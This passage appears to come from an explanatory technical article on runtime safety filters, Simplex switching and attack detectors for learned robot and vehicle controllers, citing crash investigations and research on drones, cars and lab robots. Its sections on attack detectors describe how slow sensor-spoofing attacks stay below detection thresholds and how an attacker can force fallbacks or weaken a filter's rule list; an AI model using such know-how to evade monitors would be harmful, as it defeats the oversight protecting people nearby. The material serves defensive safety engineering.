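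Zhong and colleagues treat the stop as always available, because engineers verify it in advance for every state in which the robot is meant to operate. But if the robot stops in an aisle with a forklift close behind, the forklift could reach it half a second later. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover hazards outside the robot's model, and a vehicle driving into the robot from behind may well be one.

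Filters can also switch on and off rapidly, which engineers call chattering. A filter that minimises only the next correction tends to make a sharp correction at the last moment. One step later the learned controller outputs much the same dangerous command, and the cycle repeats. Hobbs and colleagues note that these abrupt changes can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment on board and alarm passengers.

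Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduced chattering by having the filter minimise its corrections over several future steps. In flights with a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, this cut chattering by more than a factor of 4 compared with earlier predictive filters. Designers get a similar benefit with a Simplex switch by requiring extra clearance before the network regains control.

### Controllers that come to depend on the filter

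In reinforcement learning, a controller tries out commands and learns from the rewards that follow. A filter can prevent crashes during training, but it also hides the consequences of bad commands. For example, whether the robot at the disc proposes (4, 0), (2, 0) or (1, 0), the filter changes the command to (0, 0) and the robot stays where it is. The outcomes are identical, so the network can't learn which proposal was worst. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss of information as a general problem with filters that intervene abruptly.

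The pendulum networks in the Neural Simplex study had become dependent on their guardrail in this way. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested how common this dependence is by training 880 controllers, with ten random seeds for each configuration. One task was to dock a spacecraft by bringing it within 20 m of another at no more than 0.2 m/s, while the filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the two came closer. They then tested each trained controller 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm and one type of filter.

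| Task | Interventions penalised in training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, success fell by 58 percentage points when the researchers switched off a filter whose interventions had carried no penalty in training. Penalising interventions reduced the drop to 27 points, and in three dimensions there was no drop. The random seed also mattered, and some controllers in the worst group did not become dependent. Hamilton and colleagues therefore conclude that controllers sometimes become dependent on the filter. Their most consistent results came from training without a filter and penalising violations directly,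 but that is practical only in simulation, where crashes do no damage.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three ways to combine a filter with learning. Engineers can add the filter after training, but the controller may never learn to be safe. They can filter commands during training, but the controller may learn to rely on the filter. Or they can also train the controller on the filter's corrections or safety margins, so that it learns to propose safe commands itself.

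*CBF-RL* (2025) tests this last approach in simulation. Controllers trained with only the filter performed much worse when it was removed. Controllers that were also rewarded for needing little correction still reached the goal without the filter in the example shown.

*HULK* (2026) applies the method to a humanoid robot that pushes and pulls with its whole body. During training, the simulator executes the filtered joint positions, and the network loses more reward the further these are from the positions it proposed. A difference of 0.5 radians incurs about 63 per cent of the maximum penalty for this term. The researchers remove the filter before deployment and state that the deployed network does not inherit the filter's theoretical guarantee. Good test results without the filter are therefore evidence only about the situations tested.

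Another option is to keep the filter permanently. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots in a touchdown game train and play with the same filter, so they learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this option with a proof that a filter need not lower the best performance a controller can achieve within the safety limits. The proof covers performance while the filter is working, so it is little help in predicting what happens when the filter fails.

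Some designs rely heavily on the filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. In one comparison on a pendulum with this interval fixed, the filter intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps. At that rate the filter is doing most of the controlling, and engineers should assess it as the main controller.

Cao and colleagues replace the abrupt switch with a gradual blend. The robot carries out (1 − λ) times the learned command plus λ times a safe command, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. At λ = 0.5, the two commands are averaged, and the variance of the learner's random exploration falls to a quarter of its usual value. The learned command still affects the outcome, so the network keeps learning near the boundary. They tested this on a real cart that balances a pole.

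However, a blend of two reasonable commands can be dangerous. If the network steers left around a post and the safe controller steers right, the average leads straight into the post. Cao and colleagues allow a hard check on individual commands for such cases, which brings back some of the abruptness they wanted to avoid.

### Cars that braked too late, moved off again or braked for nothing

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for it to be off whenever Uber's system was driving, so that the two would not conflict. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Volvo later simulated the crash with the braking on. In the simulations, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less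 than 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's own system also delayed its emergency response. It detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, so it did not predict her path correctly. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 s before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response because it was worried about false alarms, and the car covered about 19 m in that second. The safety driver was looking at her phone, which the NTSB considered the probable cause of the crash, and it found that Uber's poor safety management contributed. Uber had added the pause and disabled Volvo's braking to prevent false or conflicting interventions, but these decisions removed braking when it was needed. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and kept Volvo's braking active alongside its own system.

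A fallback maneuver harmed a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which its fallback was to pull over out of traffic. The taxi then moved off with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 m at up to 7 mph.

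Pulling over is often better than blocking a lane, and keeping every damaged car where it stopped would be dangerous on a motorway. The fault here was that the car pulled over without first determining whether anyone was under it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a fleet can drive a very long way before anyone discovers such a fault in a fallback.

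False automatic braking is more common and usually less serious. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. It opened another into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision. This is roughly one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas and every 6,100 Hondas, but only some drivers complain, so unexpected braking is probably more common than these figures suggest.

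An unneeded stop can cause a collision even when the road ahead is empty. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and another follows one second, or 30 m, behind. If the first car brakes hard to a standstill and the second driver takes 1.5 s to react, the second car travels 45 m before it starts to slow, so it hits the first car even if its brakes are equally good. A barrier function for the distance ahead does not account for this risk.

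Automatic braking still appears to be worth having. NHTSA made it compulsory for new cars in a 2024 rule, which the agency estimated would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. The rule also includes two tests for false braking. The car has to drive over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, without braking sharply. A car that passes both could still brake falsely in other situations, such as when it encounters a shadow.

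### Why the F-16 system waits so long

The F-16's ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, was designed to intervene very late. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to decide that an automatic recovery would count as nuisance-free if it began less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, the aircraft covers about 300 m in that time. An attentive pilot would already have pulled up, so the system normally acts only when the pilot can't.

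Hobbs and colleagues list other features that serve the two requirements ranked above preventing collisions. To do no harm, the system lets pilots interrupt a recovery and does not start one if a subsystem it relies on has failed. To avoid interfering, it lets pilots switch it off or select a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. One pilot in a psychological study thought a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection.

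In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a 9 g turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By the early 2020s the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. That figure leaves out any false recoveries and any crashes the system did not prevent.

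A car's braking system has a harder job than the F-16's system because a pedestrian can change direction within a second, while the ground does not move and the F-16 carries a map of it. Designers who delay a car's braking to avoid false alarms will therefore make it brake too late in more real emergencies, as Uber's one-second pause shows.

### Why cutting the power doesn't make a balancing robot safe

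Cutting the motor's power and applying the brake brings the blade machine from the first section to a safe state. A two-legged robot, however, needs its motors to stay upright. It collapses if its joints go slack and topples if brakes lock them.

The top of a rigid, uniform pole of height L that falls from upright hits the ground at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 1.7 m pole, this is about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the pole takes about a second to reach 45 degrees, which leaves a person next to it little time to move. Someone who presses the emergency stop because the robot is too close could make it fall and injure them.

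A safer response is for the robot to crouch, kneel or sit down before cutting power. This works only while the battery, the motors, the balance sensors and some controller still function. If a failed balance sensor triggered the stop, the robot may be unable to crouch, and designers need another way to limit the harm, such as keeping people out of reach or building a lighter robot. The International Organization for Standardization has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that rely on active control to stay upright. The fallback needs the same analysis whether a barrier condition, an emergency button or an attack alarm triggers it.

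### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that cover the trade-off between a system's safety and how well it does its job. Engineers score the same system on both, with and without its monitor.

- Safety gain is the improvement in safety that the monitor brings.
- Residual hazard is the danger that remains with the monitor in place.
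- Availability cost is the performance that the system loses because of the monitor.

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes 10,000 simulated trips. Without a monitor, 20 trips end in a collision and 9,900 reach their destination. With a monitor, 8 end in a collision and 9,400 reach their destination. The safety gain is 12 fewer collisions, the residual hazard is 8 collisions, and the availability loss is 500 deliveries.

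The safety gain is a net figure, so it can hide harm done by the monitor. The monitor may have prevented 12 collisions and caused none, or it may have prevented 17 and caused 5 by stopping robots in front of other traffic. Both cases give the same three results. Engineers can distinguish them by replaying each trip under identical conditions, with and without the monitor, and counting the trips that end in a collision only when the monitor is on.

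In the two-dimensional docking task, part of the 58-point drop came from the controllers having trained with the filter. A controller trained without the filter is a fairer baseline.

The availability lost to a guardrail also needs to be reported in some detail. Hobbs and colleagues suggest recording how long a guardrail is in control, how much it changes the commands, whether it acts far from any danger, and how large a safe set it leaves to the main controller. Zhong and colleagues want developers to report how often a robot uses its fallback alongside its collision rate, since a robot can avoid collisions by stopping constantly. In 600 simulated episodes, their full system, which also ranks the allowed commands by predicted risk and progress, had a success rate 7 percentage points higher than the hard safety check alone. Better proposed commands can therefore reduce the availability lost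 to a filter without loosening its rules.

Rare harms are hard to measure. If none of the 10,000 replayed trips shows a collision caused by the monitor, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In the delivery example, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would equal a quarter of the safety gain.

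## What happens when an attack detector is allowed to take control?

An attack detector is a runtime monitor that looks for deliberate interference. On drones, rovers and cars, it mostly looks for false sensor readings, because an attacker can distort what a sensor measures without touching the vehicle's software. For example, false satellite signals can shift a GPS position, and sound can disturb a gyroscope, which measures how fast the vehicle is turning. Authentication doesn't help because the false reading comes from the genuine sensor.

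Such attacks can work faster than people can respond. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, simulated one on a real quadrotor by making its gyroscopes report a roll of 0.8 radians per second during steady flight. The controller tried to correct for the false reading, and the drone turned over and crashed. Researchers have therefore built detectors that replace sensor readings or switch controllers without waiting for a person, which means that every false alarm triggers an unnecessary intervention.

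### Comparing sensors with a prediction

Many of these detectors use a model of the vehicle to predict each sensor's next reading from the last known state and the latest commands. The difference between the actual and predicted readings is called the residual. It is never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy, wind pushes the vehicle, and the model simplifies the vehicle's motion, so the detector needs a rule for when the residual is too large.

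The cumulative-sum rule adds up residuals over time. At check t, the detector calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |rₜ| − b)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold τ. Here rₜ is the residual and b is an allowance for ordinary error. While residuals stay below b, the sum stays at or near zero.

Suppose a drone's GPS residual is usually 0.5 m, b is 1 m and τ is 5 m. An attack raises the residual to 3 m, so the sum grows by 2 m per check and the alarm comes at the third check. A gust that causes 3 m residuals for four checks triggers a false alarm. Raising τ to 10 m prevents the false alarm, because the gust raises the sum to only 8 m. But the detector then needs six checks to detect the attack, and it misses any attack of this size that lasts only four. An attack that keeps the residual below 1 m escapes detection at either threshold.

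If ordinary errors are random and independent from check to check, each equal increase in τ adds about the same detection delay but multiplies the average time between false alarms, so a high threshold can make false alarms rare with little added delay. But gusts last for many checks, so the errors they cause aren't independent, and false alarms in real weather can be far more frequent than this calculation suggests.

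*PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) prints the formula without the zero, although the software may include it. Without the zero, 1,000 quiet checks in the example would take the sum down to −500 m. The attack would then need 253 checks (about 5 seconds at 50 checks a second) to trigger the alarm, instead of three.

### What the vehicle does after an alarm

The mildest response is to alert a person and change nothing else. This leaves the safety functions as they were, but it helps only if that person has time to act.

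The vehicle can instead replace the suspect sensor's readings with the model's predictions and keep using its other sensors. But the predictions drift, so a false alarm replaces good readings with worse ones. If the model's acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.1 m/s², its position is wrong by 5 m after 10 seconds and by 45 m after 30.

Another response is to switch to a controller that relies less on the suspect sensor. How much this helps depends on how well that controller handles the conditions at the time of the alarm, such as gusty wind during a landing.

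Finally, the vehicle can shut down, which for a drone usually means landing at once. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues warn in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) that the drone may land in a dangerous place or fall into the attacker's hands. This response also lets an attacker stop the vehicle just by triggering the alarm.

### How false alarms add up

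Suppose a detector makes 50 checks a second and raises one false alarm per 100,000 checks. That is 180,000 checks and 1.8 false alarms an hour. If 1 per cent of the resulting recoveries end in a crash, the detector causes 0.018 crashes an hour, or one every 56 hours. SIL 1 requires fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, and the detector's crash rate is 1,800 times that limit.

These figures are invented, and the table shows how the result depends on them.

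| Assumptions | Crashes per hour | Multiple of SIL 1 limit |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.018 | 1,800 |
| 400 checks a second, same error rate per check | 0.144 | 14,400 |
| False alarms come in groups of ten, with one recovery per group | 0.0018 | 180 |
| One false alarm per 10 million checks | 0.00018 | 18 |
| One recovery in 10,000 ends in a crash | 0.00018 | 18 |
| One false alarm per 10 million checks and one crash per 10,000 recoveries | 0.0000018 | 0.18 |

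The calculation assumes the same crash rate for every alarm. After a false alarm the sensors still work, which should make recovery easier, but if strong wind caused the alarm, the vehicle has to recover in strong wind. The calculation also counts every crash as a dangerous failure, although a small drone that falls into an empty field may hurt nobody. Aviation has its own reliability scale, so the SIL limit serves only as a point of comparison here. Even so, a factor of 1,800 leaves a lot of room for error in the assumptions.

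The detector's value depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose every attack would crash an unprotected drone, and 4 per cent of recoveries from real attacks fail. With the original false-alarm figures, the detector prevents more crashes than it causes only if attacks happen more often than once every 53 hours. If they happen once every 1,000 hours, there are 1,800 false alarms for each real attack, and a person who receives only alerts will soon ignore them.

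### Tests on drones and rovers

Choi and colleagues replace suspect readings with those of "software sensors", which predict each physical sensor's output using a linear model fitted to recorded trips. The system checks each reading before the vehicle combines them, so it can remove one bad gyroscope without discarding the others. On the 3DR Solo quadrotor, the software sensors are reset to the real readings every 575 ms, which keeps the model's drift from causing false alarms. They also correct for wind by assuming it has hardly changed since the previous interval.

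The resets make the detector vulnerable to slow attacks. If a false GPS signal moved the position by 0.1 m in each interval without triggering the alarm, the model would start every interval from an already false position, and the error would exceed 10 m within a minute. Choi and colleagues consider such precise attacks impractical because the attacker would have to estimate the vehicle's internal readings 400 times a second. They report recovery from all the attacks they considered, on six vehicles including a real quadrotor and rover.

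In PID-Piper, the vehicle normally uses a PID controller, a standard hand-written control law that reacts to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. A neural network trained to imitate this controller runs alongside it and takes over when the accumulated difference between their outputs exceeds a threshold. This reverses the roles in Simplex, because the learned controller is the fallback.

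The roles are reversed because the PID controller overreacts to small sensor errors. In one flight, a GPS attack that caused position errors of no more than 0.2 m made it demand roll angles between −10 and 20 degrees. Its average roll error under attack was about 8 degrees, compared with 5.9 for the network at first and 0.9 after Dash and colleagues removed the inputs that magnified small errors most. Across six vehicles, three of them real, PID-Piper completed 83 per cent of missions under attacks that caused immediate disruption, with no crashes. But the network has not been proved safe, and a false alarm gives it control of a vehicle that was flying normally.

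Dash and colleagues report no false alarms for PID-Piper. They recorded 30 attack-free missions per vehicle and set the threshold from the largest differences in such missions, so we would expect a low rate in similar conditions. The result is also weak evidence about rare alarms, because thirty one-minute flights total only half an hour. A detector that averages 1.8 false alarms an hour would produce none in half an hour about 40 per cent of the time.

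PID-Piper's detector did raise false alarms in later tests by much the same team. In their 2022 paper on a system called DeLorean, Dash and colleagues simulated a 15 km/h wind without any attack, and the detector raised false alarms in three of 20 missions (15 per cent). If all 20 missions had lasted five minutes and each of those three had produced a single alarm, the rate would have been 1.8 an hour, the same as in the invented example.

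DeLorean uses PID-Piper's detector but diagnoses which sensors are under attack before it intervenes. It looks for sudden changes in the quantities each sensor measures and flags a sensor only if two separate comparisons over the last four time steps both exceed the normal range. DeLorean made unnecessary recoveries in one mission in 20, compared with three in 20 for PID-Piper's detector, a difference that could easily be chance. Dash and colleagues report a fourfold reduction, which is correct only in comparison with two other detectors they tested.

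After the diagnosis, DeLorean replaces the readings from only the sensors it identified as attacked. It starts from a state recorded before the attack and uses a model to calculate what has happened since. Slow GPS attacks went unnoticed for as long as 15 to 18 seconds, so DeLorean records in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle, to make sure it has a state from before the attack. A drone over a field may tolerate that detection delay, but the car in the earlier examples travels 300 m in 15 seconds.

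An experiment with a real drone shows why it matters how many sensors a recovery method discards. The attack affected GPS and the accelerometer, two of five sensor types. An older method by Zhang and colleagues discards every sensor and relies on past states. During take-off it sent the drone to 18 m instead of 10 m, because it had no measurement of the drone's current height, and it later landed the drone 15 m from its destination. With DeLorean on a similar flight, the drone stayed within 1.5 m of its planned path during take-off and landed at its destination.

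Dash and colleagues also compared four methods in simulation. Each table cell gives the share of missions completed, then the share that ended in a crash.

| Sensor types attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Discard all sensors | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% / 20% | 100% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| 2 | 20% / 56% | 20% / 64% | 84% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| 3 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 84% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
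| 4 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 82% / 4% | 88% / 4% |
| 5 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 82% / 4% | 82% / 4% |

The ranking comes from DeLorean's own developers, and the numbers vary widely with the test. In the PID-Piper paper, the software sensors completed 13 per cent of missions, and PID-Piper completed 83 per cent rather than 100. On four real vehicles, DeLorean completed about 92 per cent of missions without a crash.

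A mission counts as complete if the vehicle ends within 10 m of its destination without crashing or stalling. The DeLorean tests included no obstacles, so a drone that climbed 8 m too high only went off course, whereas it would have crashed if it had been flying under a bridge. All three teams also simulated attacks by altering sensor readings in software, which leaves out any other effects a physical attack might have on a sensor.

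### When the monitor's own readings are false

These vehicles normally run on hand-written control laws. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, considers a learned controller in a Simplex design and asks when the monitor can still determine whether to switch controllers. Simplex proofs usually assume that the monitor has access to the true state, or that its errors are random with a measurable rate, but errors caused by an attacker have no such rate.

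If a car has two distance sensors, one reading 20 m and the other 60 m, and an attacker may control either of them, no calculation on these two readings can reveal which is false. A third sensor solves this because the two correct readings form a majority. In general, a system that measures one quantity directly needs 2q + 1 sensors to withstand q false ones.

Al-Eryani's condition extends this to systems whose sensors measure different things. A system is observable if its full state can be calculated from a history of measurements and a model of how it behaves. For example, speed can be calculated from a record of positions. The condition requires the system to stay observable after any 2q measurement channels are removed, where q is the number the attacker controls. Removing only q is not enough, because an attacker who falsifies q channels could still make a dangerous state produce the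 same measurements as a safe state in which a different q channels were falsified.

The exact result applies to noiseless measurements and to a monitor that intervenes only after the state has left a permitted region. The second restriction matters because a monitor can always keep the system safe by switching to the fallback whenever safety is uncertain. The condition determines whether the monitor can do so without needless switching.

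But the monitor may not need the full state. In Al-Eryani's main example, a learned controller balances load among six mobile phone cells arranged in a ring. Six measurements come from phones, which an attacker might own, and two come from counters inside the base stations. This network can withstand one false channel if the monitor needs the full state, and three if safety depends only on the total load.

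A third internal counter makes a larger difference because the three counters can determine the state on their own, even if all six phone measurements are false at once. The counters' positions also matter. With only two counters, the network withstood two false channels when the counters were next to each other but only one when they were far apart. Al-Eryani warns that other layouts could reverse this result.

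He then simulated an attack on two channels, one more than the network could withstand, and compared five monitors. The load deviation has to stay below 1.

| Monitor | Highest deviation | Switch to fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts one possible state, which the attacker can choose | 52.9 | Never |
| Uses an ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Switches as soon as the possible states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
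| Switches when any possible state leaves the permitted region | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| Same rule, but applied to an outdated state | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The least-squares monitor is closest to current practice, and it kept the network safe in this test. So failing the condition doesn't mean that every ordinary monitor will fail against every attack. The last row shows the effect of delay. The monitor estimates the state from past measurements, so it switches too late unless the estimate is carried forward to the present.

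Considering every possible state is the best of these rules because it stays safe and switches later than the most cautious monitor. An attacker who pushes the system far enough can still force the fallback at will. Al-Eryani describes this as trading a safety failure for a loss of availability, which is reasonable for a phone network that only runs less efficiently. But on a vehicle, the attacker can trigger whatever hazards the fallback has.

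With noisy measurements, the monitor avoids needless switches only if

γ ≥ 2v̄ / (τ − τ₀)

Here γ measures how clearly the least visible safety-relevant change shows up once 2q channels are removed, and v̄ is the maximum noise over the measurement period. The monitor switches at a deviation of τ, and the learned controller should be free to run at deviations up to τ₀. In one example, with γ = 0.913, τ = 0.30 and τ₀ = 0.20, the monitor can tolerate noise up to about 0.046.

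Engineers should report γ as well as the number of false channels a system can withstand. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's model from data, an error of about 0.14 per cent wrongly raised the calculated number from one to three but hardly changed γ. Model errors also hamper attackers. When the attacker's model had a 1 per cent error, the monitor could detect the attack in 92 per cent of simulated cases.

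Cross-checking learned agents against one another does not replace trusted measurements. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scores five agents by how well their reports agree. When one agent was wrong on its own, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when all five agents drew the correct conclusions from false data, their reports agreed and no score fell below 0.48, even though the network went far outside its safe region.

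The argument for the condition is sound in the simple cases one can check by hand, but the numbers are preliminary. They come from a single-author preprint that simulates simplified networks, and its code is not yet public. The main result also assumes that the attacker always controls the same channels.

Each of the DeLorean vehicles has only one GPS receiver, and its other sensors cannot determine its horizontal position. If safety depends on that position, for instance because a wall is nearby, the vehicle fails the condition with even one false channel. DeLorean and the software sensors can still recover because they store a state from before the attack, but that protection weakens as their predictions drift.

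### When the filter and controller share a sensor

Having several sensors is not enough if one cause can affect more than one of them. Three identical gyroscopes might all respond to the same sound, so the 3DR Solo has gyroscopes from different manufacturers. A camera shared by the controller and its safety filter is a more serious problem, even if glare never blinds it.

Suppose the car from the earlier examples travels at 20 m/s and needs 25 m to stop. Its camera places an obstacle 15 m farther away than it is. The filter calculates correctly from this wrong distance, so it lets the learned controller hold its speed until the apparent distance falls to 25 m. The true distance is then 10 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s, or 56 km/h, despite braking.

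An attack detector may also miss this error. If the camera's distance reading has been off by 15 m since it first detected the obstacle, the model's prediction starts from the same false distance, so the reading and prediction agree and the residual is zero. Detectors of this kind are good at finding sudden changes but not consistent errors.

A shared map causes similar failures. If it lacks a new wall, neither the controller nor the filter will avoid the wall unless another sensor detects it. Even if the map is correct, an error in the vehicle's position on it shifts every obstacle by the same amount for both the controller and the filter.

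The shared part that is easiest to overlook is often the state estimate, which software calculates from several sensors. A false reading from one sensor can distort quantities that others measure correctly, and the error reaches every component that uses the estimate. PID-Piper has this weakness because its network and PID controller both use the same state estimate. Training the network on less sensitive inputs reduces the effect but doesn't make the two independent.

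Systems with separate cameras can still fail together if their software learned from the same examples. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey learned models that predict the results of an action, and warn that combining prediction with control or evaluation can create common failures through shared data and internal representations. If such a model both proposes a robot's path and judges whether it is safe, an obstacle missing from its internal representation will be missing from both steps.

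If the filter has its own sensor, engineers have to decide what the vehicle does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, make independent errors and raise false alarms equally often. If the car brakes when either reports an obstacle, it misses only one in a million but brakes falsely about twice as often as with one sensor. If it waits for both to agree, false braking almost disappears, but it misses about two obstacles in 1,000, twice as many as with the camera alone.

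## Where does the separation fail when the controller's own outputs are the hazard?

A learned controller can cause an accident even when every sensor reading is accurate, nobody has attacked the system and every part works. For example, if a laboratory robot pours hydrochloric acid into a beaker that already holds bleach, the mixture gives off chlorine, a poisonous gas. The command specifies the same tilt, speed and volume as it would for an empty beaker. It comes from the right controller, and the arm carries it out exactly.

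Security measures let this command through because they check who sent it and whether that sender has permission. A sandbox limits only the channel the command travels through, and the security environment of IEC TR 63069 doesn't help because the dangerous command comes from inside it. Conventional safety analysis mainly covers faults, such as a broken wire or a stuck valve, and there are none here. A company can therefore have good security and safety engineers but nobody responsible for the pour.

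Safety engineers have long asked what happens when a controller commands the wrong thing, and the car industry has a standard, ISO 21448, that covers harm from insufficient performance. But engineers can read a hand-written program to see which wrong commands it might send. With a neural network, they have to assume that any command within the motors' limits is possible, and whether a command is dangerous may depend on circumstances such as what is in a beaker.

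### Whatever stops the pour performs a safety function

Suppose a program compares the two chemicals and blocks the pour. It performs a safety function because it exists to prevent a specific hazard, even if its developers call it a guardrail or a content filter. It therefore needs a reliability target.

Suppose the robot pours 20 times an hour and the network proposes a dangerous mixture once in 1,000 pours, or once every 50 hours. If the laboratory will tolerate one accident in 100,000 hours, the program may miss at most 1 dangerous pour in 2,000. That target is demanding because the program has to track what every container holds.

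The program also needs protection from attack. An intruder can defeat it without touching the robot by deleting bleach from its list of incompatible chemicals. An intruder who cannot reach the program can still invalidate the calculation by making the network produce dangerous pours more often. If one pour in ten becomes dangerous, the program has to stop two an hour instead of one every 50 hours. At the same miss rate of 1 in 2,000, there will be an accident about every 1,000 hours, or six weeks. The safety engineer's estimate of how often the program has to act therefore depends on the security of the controller.

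### The reply: don't trust the controller at all

Engineers can put a conventional safety function around the network and assume that the network will do the worst thing it can. This approach is meant to remove the need to trust the network.

The separation works well for many hazards. Suppose a network controls a heater under a flask of solvent that becomes dangerous above 80 °C. A temperature probe and a relay can cut the power at 75 °C, which leaves room for the solvent to warm by a few more degrees after the heater goes off. This requires no knowledge of the network, because the relay opens even if the network is still commanding full power.

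The relay is enough because engineers can state the hazard as a temperature, a simple probe measures temperature reliably, the flask is safe once the heater is off, and the network has no protective job of its own. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the argument for relying on the relay fails.

Some hazards can't be fully specified. A household robot that tidies a kitchen might leave a knife within a toddler's reach or put a plastic bowl on a hot stove. Engineers can write a rule against each, but they can't list every case. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged reprint of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, vague specifications can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because defining a safety function depends on the specification. A cruder rule, such as a ban on touching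 knives, would prevent the knife hazard. But simple limits can restrict a learned controller so much that it behaves like the limiter, which leaves little reason to use a network.

In other cases, detecting the hazard takes learned perception. A force sensor cannot identify what is in a beaker. A network that reads labels through a camera might, but then the safety function contains the kind of component that engineers couldn't prove safe. If it uses the controller's camera, the safety function and the controller can also fail together. Changing the room is often better. With a barcode on every container, or a locked cabinet that keeps bleach away from the acid bench, a much simpler device can perform the safety function.

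The equipment may also have no safe state that the safety function can reach in time. Aircraft and balancing robots are the usual examples, but the laboratory robot has the same problem. If a filter freezes the arm while it is pouring acid, the beaker stays tilted and the acid keeps flowing. The filter has to either act before the pour starts or be able to turn the beaker upright.

Finally, the controller may itself provide the protection. If a network is meant to detect a gas leak and close a valve, the danger is that it sends no command. A filter can block or change a command, but it can't tell that a necessary one is missing unless it has its own leak detector. If a conventional detector is good enough, engineers can use it to close the valve and stop relying on the network. If only the network can recognise the leak, the network itself must have the required safety integrity.

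Engineers have to check these conditions for each hazard, because one machine can pose several. A conventional force limit can protect people from the laboratory robot's arm but not from chlorine. Three recent systems show how much filters can do about the harder hazards.

### A battery hazard without a collision

A metal object short-circuits a charged battery cell if it bridges both terminals, but not if it touches only one. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated a robot arm that carries objects past a battery module. Its controller was OpenVLA, a robot policy that follows verbal instructions, and they gave it ordinary instructions to move an item. They called an episode hazardous if the object came within 20 mm of both terminals at once, even if the arm hit nothing.

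For the main comparison, the researchers set the terminals 50 mm apart on the arm's route. A filter predicted the object's position three steps ahead and rejected any command that would bring the object too close to both terminals. They compared four responses to a rejected command.

| Response to a rejected command | Tasks completed | Hazardous episodes | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
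| No filter | 45% | 27% | none |
| Hold position | 15% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 43% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Correct the command as little as possible | 47% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Search for a similar permitted command | 50% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding position reduced the robot's completed tasks by two-thirds and was no safer than retreating. The filter intervened ten times as often as with retreat, probably because the network kept outputting the same move and the filter kept blocking it, much as with the robot stuck behind the disc. Assuming that stopping is the safe response would have led to the wrong choice of fallback here.

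The quadratic programs described earlier are designed to make the smallest possible correction. In this test, that approach left nine times as many hazardous episodes as retreat, because it keeps the object close to the edge of the forbidden region. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since Cao and colleagues chose the safety margins with retreat as the fallback and kept them for the other responses. A wider margin might have helped the small corrections. Their correction method was also an approximation without a formal guarantee.

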